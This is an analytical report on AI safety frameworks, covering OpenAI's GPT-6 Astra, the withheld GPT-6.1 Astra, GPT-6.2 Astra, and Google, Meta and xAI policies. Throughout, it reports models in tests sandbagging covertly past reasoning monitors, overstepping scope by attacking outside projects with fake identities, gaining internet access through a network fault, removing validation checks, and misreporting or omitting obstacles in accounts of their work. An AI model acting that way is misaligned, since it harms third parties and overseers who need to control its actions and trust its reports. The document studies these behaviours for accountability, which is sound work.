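The system card does not explain how Irregular's finding fits with OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra defeated a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular and OpenAI may have defined "hardened" differently. The condition also refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's detailed account covers two. A strict reader could therefore place Astra slightly below the threshold, but OpenAI chose the more cautious rating.

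There is less evidence for the second condition. In Irregular's test of long attacks, Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average success rate was 59%, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's. The card does not state whether these attacks were novel or their targets hardened. Meeting one condition is enough, and OpenAI does not specify which one Astra met, but its summary of the model's abilities closely follows the wording of the first.

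OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. For each biology test, the system card gives the score that would indicate that a model has reached a threshold. One of the four current tests for Critical capability asks the model to predict how well altered virus shells will assemble. Astra scored 0.528 on it, below the mark of 0.600, which OpenAI calls preliminary. The card gives no comparable marks for the cyber tests, so the Critical cyber rating depends more on judgement.

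A rating below a threshold is also reliable only if the model performed as well as it could in the tests. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read its reasoning detected this less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. The test does not show that Astra would underperform without being told to, but OpenAI has less protection against ratings that are too low than it had with earlier models.

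### How well the safeguards worked

The system card compares how well Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol resist misuse and avoid harmful actions of their own. Most of these tests left out the filters and monitoring that protect the public version.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak prompts about cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get around a reviewer's refusal of an action | 5% | 0% |
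| Tried to get around other warnings or barriers | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work, with rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in refusing jailbreaks is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval is 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly on them, and the gap does not measure how much safer Astra is in ordinary use. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned one attacker's habits.

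Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the prompts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten such prompts would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and the public version has classifiers that block some of what the model would allow. Refusals alone would be a weak defence against a persistent attacker, so the results with all safeguards on matter more.

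In those tests, cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench. An automated search found new jailbreaks that did get help with developing attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. Four private companies also tried to break the safeguards, with feedback on which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The card does not report how many hours the companies spent, so readers cannot judge how much their failure shows.

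The tests of Astra's own behaviour show large improvements, but Astra may have recognised some of them as tests. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness that the model put into words does not account for the improvement. However, Astra drew more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

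Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious and did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo had only three days with the model.

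OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra as a further safeguard. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. It runs while the agent works, so a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's API. Astra's reasoning reveals less than that of earlier models, and OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline beyond a limit it did not publish.

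### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a problem that OpenAI's own tests had not shown. The institute tested whether Astra would attack outside software projects to complete its task. It simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models stood in for the internet, so Astra could not harm anyone.

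According to the system card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, created fake identities to deceive the developers, and made useful contributions to win their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

In a subset of runs that AISI examined, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope for the exercise, but often went beyond those limits anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

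AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. If the model attacks only targets it has identified as fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released Astra.

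On 28 September AISI reported that Astra had carried out this kind of attack more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both can be correct, because OpenAI's hacking test measured attacks on two services planted next to the task, while AISI's test covered outside projects. Even a score of zero on OpenAI's test would have been a poor guide to the result of AISI's.

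The framework counts reliable obedience to vague instructions as an argument for release, but in AISI's test, Astra did far worse when the instructions did not state the limits. OpenAI published this result in the system card without explaining how it weighed the result in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient.

### The framework or the Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its security when it learned how capable Astra might be. OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the measures can be sorted by cause using OpenAI's own accounts and dates.

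| Measure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Suspending the use of internet-connected tools and code execution by advanced models in research systems | The break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The break-in |
| Hold on the largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools | The Critical finding |
| Strictest security for Astra, with a pause for work that fell short | Mainly the Critical finding |
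| Delay to the release while OpenAI strengthened and tested safeguards | Mainly the Critical finding |

On 1 September, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. The pause is easily mistaken for a response to the Astra finding because OpenAI described both in the same announcement on 18 August. The pause appears to have ended by then, so it must have started by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

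The break-in alone gave OpenAI less reason to delay the public release. It had exposed weaknesses in the company's research systems, and OpenAI believed, based on later tests, that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented it. The company could have repaired the research systems and released Astra with similar safeguards, but the framework required stronger ones because Astra might have Critical capability.

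The effect of the written threshold cannot be fully separated from that of the break-in. The break-in may have made OpenAI's leaders more willing to rate Astra cautiously, and it did influence how they tested the model. OpenAI designed the test with off-limits systems after the incident, using the same kind of hacking tasks. A company under less public scrutiny might also have interpreted the framework more loosely.

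### The missing standard for resuming

The framework gave OpenAI a clear reason to slow down but much less guidance on what to do next. Read literally, it required the company to halt Astra's development until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused only the work that fell short of its new security requirements.

OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the Critical standard, or that the rule did not fully apply until the company confirmed the rating on 1 September. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI followed the rule, because the published framework details security controls only for High models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was still rewriting it.

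OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and that judgement is just as hard to check. The system card summarises the internal Safeguards Report but leaves out the efficacy thresholds that the framework calls for. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreak prompts, but readers can't tell whether 85% would have been enough. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that it rated High and that scored 79.8% on the same kind of test. A Critical model presumably needs a higher score, but OpenAI has not published how much higher.

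There are good reasons not to reduce the decision to one number. The safeguards work in layers, so a weakness in one may not matter if another is strong, and OpenAI withheld some details that could help attackers. But without revealing how any safeguard works, it could publish how long skilled testers must search for a universal jailbreak and not find one, as METR's template does for biological weapons. If OpenAI followed its own procedure, it set thresholds of some kind for Astra's safeguards before it approved the release.

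## OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra: a model refused release for its behaviour

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after it began selling GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the new model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but more likely to exceed its instructions and less reliable in telling users what it had done. OpenAI did not cite any dangerous capability, and ten weeks later it still does not appear to have published which test the model failed, its score or the pass mark.

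### What the tests found

OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. Most of the public detail about the tests comes from The Wall Street Journal's article or a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relayed the Journal's report that the model behaved more deceptively than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose which actions it had taken.

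The model was also more prone to scope violations. Digital Trends reported that it could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe.

Each fault makes the other more serious. If an agent changes the wrong file, the user can restore it, but a false report may keep the user from finding out in time. OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex work with less human help, so users would have depended more on its reports.

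The press accounts give no failure rates, and they differ on how badly the model did. Jain said the model "didn't quite" meet the bar, which suggests it fell only slightly short. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that it had scored poorly on alignment tests. Without the rates, customers can't tell whether the withheld model was slightly or much worse than the one on sale.

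### Persistence against scope

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, where a model stops before it has finished a task. But it had become worse at staying within scope, which is the other side of Jain's trade-off.

An AI agent should try another way when it meets a technical obstacle, such as a program that crashes, but it should stop and ask when it reaches a limit of its authority, such as a folder it has no permission to open. If reinforcement learning rewards a model mainly for finishing tasks, the model may learn to get past both kinds of obstacle. It may also learn to leave obstacles out of its reports if the grading software gives higher marks to reports of success.

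That is only a possible explanation. In September, OpenAI had not identified the cause of the regressions and planned to investigate it. Its later tests did find models behaving this way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, describes AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour in other models. These agents found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed validation checks that were blocking them, and made up replacement records without telling the user.

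GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also did better on OpenAI's tests of staying within scope, so the trade-off is not inevitable. A developer can also measure the two qualities separately, using some tasks in which the agent should keep trying and others in which it should stop, and set a pass mark for each quality. The trade-off helps explain why GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but it doesn't justify leaving the release standard unwritten.

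### A higher bar for users than for staff

Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", according to a story by KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, based on BBC reporting. This implies that a model can be good enough for staff but not for customers.

OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026), so it is unclear whether staff went on using the model. Jackson reported that OpenAI would still build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, which is the general-purpose model that a developer trains further to make a product.

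A forum post from early September, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, mentions that version 6.1 already existed. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed OpenAI's alignment evaluation for internal use and then failed the one for release, this would fit Jain's description of two bars. OpenAI has not confirmed that the model went through both evaluations.

A separate incident makes the question of internal use harder to settle. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Digital Trends reported that the halt also covered running those models with tools. Staff may therefore have been unable to use GPT-6.1 Astra as an agent on the day OpenAI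 refused to release it, because of the containment failure rather than the model's own test results.

A lower internal bar is defensible because staff have to use a model to discover its faults, and OpenAI monitors all internal work in which models use tools. IT之家 reported that the company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. However, the safety of the lower bar depends on the monitoring, because employees can connect models to internal code, messages and infrastructure, where an agent that oversteps could do more damage than in most customers' accounts. ITPro pointed out that most of the recent incidents with rogue agents had come from internal evaluations, not from customers.

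### GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale the next day

On the day of the refusal, an OpenAI spokesperson said that other models would be released soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (2026). The next day, the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual developer conference. It was the first model in the 6.1 series to reach the public (Schenck, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, 2026).

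OpenAI's decisions to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and release GPT-6.1 Sol look more contradictory than they were because the models share a version number. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol, the company's cheaper line. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra and comes close to it in coding, computer use and professional work. According to Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* (2026), the model also improved in transparency, handling user intent and following safety restrictions. It made no attempt to bypass an automated safety review.

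These areas are close to the ones in which GPT-6.1 Astra got worse. A rule that no model may behave worse than the one it replaces would have allowed the release of GPT-6.1 Sol but not Astra. But the rule would compare the two models with different predecessors, so it doesn't show that Sol behaved better than Astra. Customers had reason to want a direct comparison of the two, because OpenAI first offered Sol in ChatGPT Work and Codex, where models act as agents, and not in ordinary chat.

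### The search for a published standard

The published version of the Preparedness Framework cannot have set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, because it tracks only dangerous capabilities. It also lists "undermining safeguards" as a subject for research, which is closer to the model's faults, but that subject did not meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch. That promise fits the refusal better, but it does not specify what a model must achieve to pass.

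OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the refusal, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still developing a framework to turn this into rules. The guidelines concern training, so a model could be trained in full compliance with them and still have no defined standard to meet at release.

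OpenAI described its three-stage process in more detail on 18 November. It wrote that it evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI's checks differ by stage. During research, it trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models then try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. IT之家 reported that once staff start using a model for practical work, the company watches especially for models that bypass security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

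At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The question is sensible because a fault that is tolerable in a sealed test environment may be intolerable in an agent with access to someone's email. But two reviewers could answer it differently, and an outsider could not check either answer. OpenAI wrote that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra "to meet our safety standards", so it regards the refusal as applying standards it already had.

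The December post on measuring alignment names the kinds of test that would be relevant. Those for GPT-6.2 checked, among other things, whether agents exceed their permissions, attack systems outside their task, and conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stop them from finishing. OpenAI gives no pass marks for these tests in the post. It says decisions about training and deploying models rest on "a much broader body of evidence" than scores on fixed tests, including observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and attempts to provoke misbehaviour.

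OpenAI has good reasons to look beyond the scores, because models increasingly recognise tests and rare failures may not appear in testing. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about how a test worked surprised the researchers by respecting warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The scores still had some value, since models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

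That result modestly supports a relative pass mark, which requires scores to rank models correctly but not to predict the true failure rate. OpenAI could keep the wider evidence as a further reason to refuse release. It could also publish GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the tests it already described in GPT-6 Astra's system card. This would reveal little that could help an attacker, since customers cannot use the withheld model.

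Outside assessors may eventually verify parts of the process. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo will place six people in OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they may provide little information about why OpenAI released one model and refused another.

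### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same bar

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model's system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that measure work by agents. But both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

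| Model | Compared with | Staying within scope | Reporting on its work | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Worse | Worse | Withheld, 28 September |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Better at following safety restrictions | More transparent | Released, 29 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests | More likely to omit known obstacles | Released, 17 November |

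The fault that worsened in GPT-6.2 Astra is related to one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. Jain had objected to how the earlier model reported its work to users, and in December OpenAI listed concealing obstacles under the heading of misleading users. A rule against any regression in honest reporting would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra as well. OpenAI either had no such rule in September or did not apply it in November.

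OpenAI could still have applied the same standard to both models, because the regression in GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much smaller. For example, if GPT-6 Astra had left out a known obstacle in 2% of its reports, GPT-6.1 Astra in 10% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 3%, a limit of 5% would explain both decisions. If GPT-6.1 Astra's rate had also been 3%, OpenAI must have relaxed the limit or refused release for another reason. The real rates for GPT-6.1 Astra are not public, so nobody outside the company can make this comparison.

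The combination of faults may also have been decisive. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority more often and was less honest about its actions, while GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have become worse only at reporting what it did. Leaving an obstacle out of a report is also less serious than claiming an action that never took place, though either could mislead a user who relies on it.

A third possibility is that OpenAI accepted the fault because it had strengthened the safeguards. According to the card, it expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and restricted access to the more permissive versions. Monitoring can stop a harmful action, but it does less to protect a user whose agent leaves a failed step out of its report.

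OpenAI disclosed the regression in the card's opening summary, where customers were likely to see it. It also reported that the models had become easier to jailbreak and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. thezvi credited the company with stating this plainly but was less reassured by the similar alignment scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he regards an unchanged score as a sign that alignment has worsened. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which supports his concern.

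OpenAI still described GPT-6.1 Astra as held back the day after its successor, GPT-6.2, went on sale in November. The company may have used what it learned to build GPT-6.2, but GPT-6.1 Astra had missed its October launch and been overtaken. In practice, OpenAI withheld that version, even though Beaumont called the decision a delay in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026).

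### The undefined limit on monitoring

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit in how much a model's reasoning reveals to monitors, but it did not define that limit.

The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, tested that promise. Its card reports that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI released it anyway, presumably because it judged the decline to be within the limit. The release is equally consistent with OpenAI not having set a limit yet, or having raised it. Customers cannot tell which happened, so the promise does not help them predict when OpenAI would refuse to release the next model.

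Monitoring can still be useful even if a model evades it in some tests. Many of these tests instruct the model to evade the monitor, and thezvi notes that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning. But he expects monitoring of reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters, and he sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to prevent this.

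The limit matters for release decisions because OpenAI uses monitoring as a safeguard against the behaviour that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. If a model's reasoning no longer mentions that an action breaks the rules, monitors have to detect the violation from the action alone, which may be too late.

OpenAI could define the limit without revealing how its monitors work. For example, it could state that monitors must catch at least 90% of sabotage attempts in a fixed set of private tests, with no more than one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary tasks. The false-alarm requirement is necessary because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every attempt. The limit should be absolute, so that small declines cannot add up.

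OpenAI has since given monitoring a larger role in its proposals. On 30 November, it published an essay calling for shared standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each level of capability. The essay proposed that the criteria for the first level focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Such a standard would need a specific number, which OpenAI did not include in its own promise.

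### Praise and criticism from outside

Most of the experts who commented publicly thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that companies would stop a release when safety tests fall short. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker refusing to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

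The comparison is a good argument for the refusal, but it also shows that the decision lacked a published standard that outsiders could test. Carmakers have to meet published braking requirements, and an independent laboratory can test whether a car meets them. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined "staying within scope", and Baronchelli said that the model's likelihood of causing harm could not be judged from the available information.

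Much of the criticism concerned who made the decision. Jackson thought OpenAI had probably chosen correctly but called it negligent to leave such choices to a private company with strong financial reasons to release its best model. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute wanted independent, government-approved regulators to verify safety, KBC reported. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge stressed that independent tests by bodies such as the UK's AISI were needed. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield argued for enforceable, government-led rules and thought talk of slowing down development was irrelevant.

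An outside regulator would also need a written standard. Without one, customers would know that the decision came from someone with less to gain from a release, but they could not predict it or check whether the regulator treated two models alike.

Jackson also considered whether OpenAI had staged the refusal to make its technology look powerful. He doubted it, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Cancelling a major product the day before a developer conference was a harmful way to get attention, but the harm was limited because OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and had GPT-6.1 Sol ready for the conference.

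OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from a worse model but left them with GPT-6 Astra, which had also behaved badly in tests. AISI published a report the same day on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. In some cases, the model had used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often suspected that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment testing team, wrote that it also attacked targets it had stated were real.

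Barez cautioned that training a model to pass the test that revealed a fault may not fix the underlying cause. He called for evidence that an improvement holds beyond that test. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that would mean comparing its scores with those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra on new tasks that OpenAI had not used to train any of the three.

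## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the other published frameworks

Ten companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic had published a safety framework by December 2025. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. At least five of the twelve frameworks have changed since then, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft.

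The current frameworks of Google, Meta and xAI give no example of a model that the company refused to release, delayed or withdrew because of its standard, and none of the companies promises to announce such a decision. Meta now publishes several numerical thresholds, while xAI has dropped the two it had.

### Google's critical capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, centres on critical capability levels. Each describes an ability that could lead to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. There are five:

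- The model helps people with low to medium resources enough with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add to the expected harm on a severe scale.
- It helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to have the same effect.
- It can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google calls this level exploratory.
- Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates.
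- It could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

None of these levels includes a number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that version 2.0 of Google's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration. Google removed the figure in version 3.0 and has not restored it. Anthropic's comparable threshold still specifies a doubling.

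Before a new model's first release, Google's staff test how close it is to each level. They also set alert thresholds slightly below the levels, to catch a model that might reach a level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the critical level, staff may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it can be sensible, because a model may master a test long before it becomes dangerous, but Google does not publish the alert thresholds in the framework, so readers cannot tell when staff change them.

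### What Google counts as acceptable risk

If a model is below every level, Google considers its risk acceptable. If it has reached a level for misuse, Google may release it once "the appropriate governance function" decides that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Staff must support that decision with a safety case. Google does not define "acceptable", so release depends on its own judgment.

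Google lists what it may consider:

- how well the safeguards work
- how widely it will release the model
- how often people have tried to misuse similar models
- what other companies' public models can do, and how well those companies protect them.

Comparing its models with rivals' could weaken Google's standard without anyone noticing. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with poor safeguards, Google can conclude that its own would add little risk. OpenAI must publicly announce when it relaxes its requirements because of a rival, but Google treats the comparison as an ordinary part of its assessment and makes no such promise.

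The misuse rule applies only to releases outside the company. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, Google also requires approval before "high-risk" internal use, such as building security infrastructure or automating research. Neither rule requires approval for further development. Google has separate requirements for protecting the model's weights.

Version 3.1 added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One level concerns behaviour, and a model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google may then release the model if safeguards make the risk acceptable, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. Version 3.0 had no acceptance criteria for misaligned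 models. The new level would not cover an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, unless the agent also had the abilities that define the level.

Google has become less specific about who decides. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, according to Stelling and colleagues, and version 3.0 replaced them with an unnamed "governance function". The new governance section in version 3.1 mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but no particular body. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of expert grades for nine AI companies, concludes that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". Google may have such a body, but until it describes one, customers cannot tell whether anyone could stop a launch that the executives wanted.

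If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities. It makes no similar commitment to inform customers.

### The outcomes that Meta wants to prevent

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from 7 April 2026, covers eight catastrophic outcomes. Meta chose the outcomes first, then identified the abilities that could cause them.

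| Area | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Easier or cheaper attacks that cause mass casualties or significant financial loss; automated attacks through unknown flaws in popular software; fraud and scams on a very large scale |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skills; high-impact weapons made by skilled groups; new kinds of biological weapon |
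| Loss of control | People can no longer assess a model's safety before deployment; people can no longer monitor it in use |

For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios. In one, an AI system finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Meta rates a model by how much it could contribute to any scenario before safeguards. A model is "high" risk if its deployment could contribute substantially. It is "critical" if continued development could contribute substantially, or if deployment would enable a scenario that would otherwise be impossible and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned setting.

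### What Meta says about not deploying

In the first version of its framework, from February 2025, Meta's response to a high-risk model was "Do not release", and its response to a critical-risk one was "Stop". Meta has since changed these to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute counted Meta among four leading companies that had weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

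The change may be smaller than it looks from the headings. Meta still commits to deploying a model rated high or critical only if it has put safeguards in place and shown that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The ratings should also cover more models now, because a model only has to contribute substantially to a threat scenario. Previously it had to "uniquely enable" one, so a model that merely matched what rivals offered might not have counted.

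Meta's rule for continuing development is less clear. In the framework's main table, Meta requires catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels", but in the explanation below it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The second condition is stricter and easier to check, because Meta defines "moderate".

Meta's most specific rule concerns cyberattacks. Testers first give the model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If it scores 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high and will not deploy it as planned until testers have tested it on more difficult and realistic attacks. An outsider with the scores could tell whether this rule required a delay.

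A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that solves each challenge on 13% of attempts would score about 75% (1 − 0.87^10) and reach the mark. Meta gives the Cybench exercises, which Claude Mythos Preview had already mastered, as an example of a simple challenge. The most capable models will therefore nearly always need the second round. Meta's examples of a high result in that round include completing one realistic attack on a corporate network without setting off standard defences.

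The thresholds for safeguards and behaviour are more lenient. Before releasing a model above moderate risk, Meta expects it to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a biological weapons test, and at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. Meta calls these thresholds illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier models.

Meta also requires a score of at least 40% on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. If a higher score means more honesty, as the wording suggests, a model could lie in up to 60% of cases and still pass. The requirement applies only to models that have reached certain capability checkpoints, such as completing most software tasks that would take a professional two hours. Meta may revise the threshold, and it weighs the result alongside other evidence.

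Meta is clearer than Google about who decides. The Director of Alignment and Risk manages the assessments, and the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the director, must approve deployment. This makes a known person responsible but gives nobody an independent veto. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also objected that Meta's board has no power over deployment decisions.

Meta promises a preparedness report with each major release. It also plans to publish a description of how its models should behave and to report how well each model follows it. Customers could learn about faults in a released model from these reports, but Meta would not need to publish one for a model it refused to release.

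### xAI's numerical marks and their removal

On 30 December, xAI (2025) published a framework that set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its rate of dishonesty on MASK had to be below 1 in 2. xAI planned to add more thresholds. The version that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) contains neither condition and gives no reason for removing them.

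Under the new framework, xAI will proceed with a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable". Staff consider test results, safety margins, the likely scale of harm and the reliability of the tests, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment". xAI may still use the old thresholds internally, but customers can no longer hold it to them. The framework also mentions risk tiers without defining them, and does not identify who makes the decision.

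xAI's old limit on restricted questions was fairly demanding on paper, since it would have required a refusal rate above 95%, compared with Meta's 80% on a different test. But if a model answered just under 5% of such questions, someone who asked 14 would still have had about an even chance of getting at least one answer, if the results were independent. xAI wrote the questions with SecureBio and used them internally, and it did not specify whether testers had to try jailbreaks, so outsiders could not have repeated the test or judged how difficult it was.

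The MASK limit was much weaker. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a forum post about an earlier version of the framework, objected that MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That is a good reason not to use the test as the main safeguard against losing control of a model. But honesty under pressure still matters to customers, so a better standard would have kept the test and lowered the limit.

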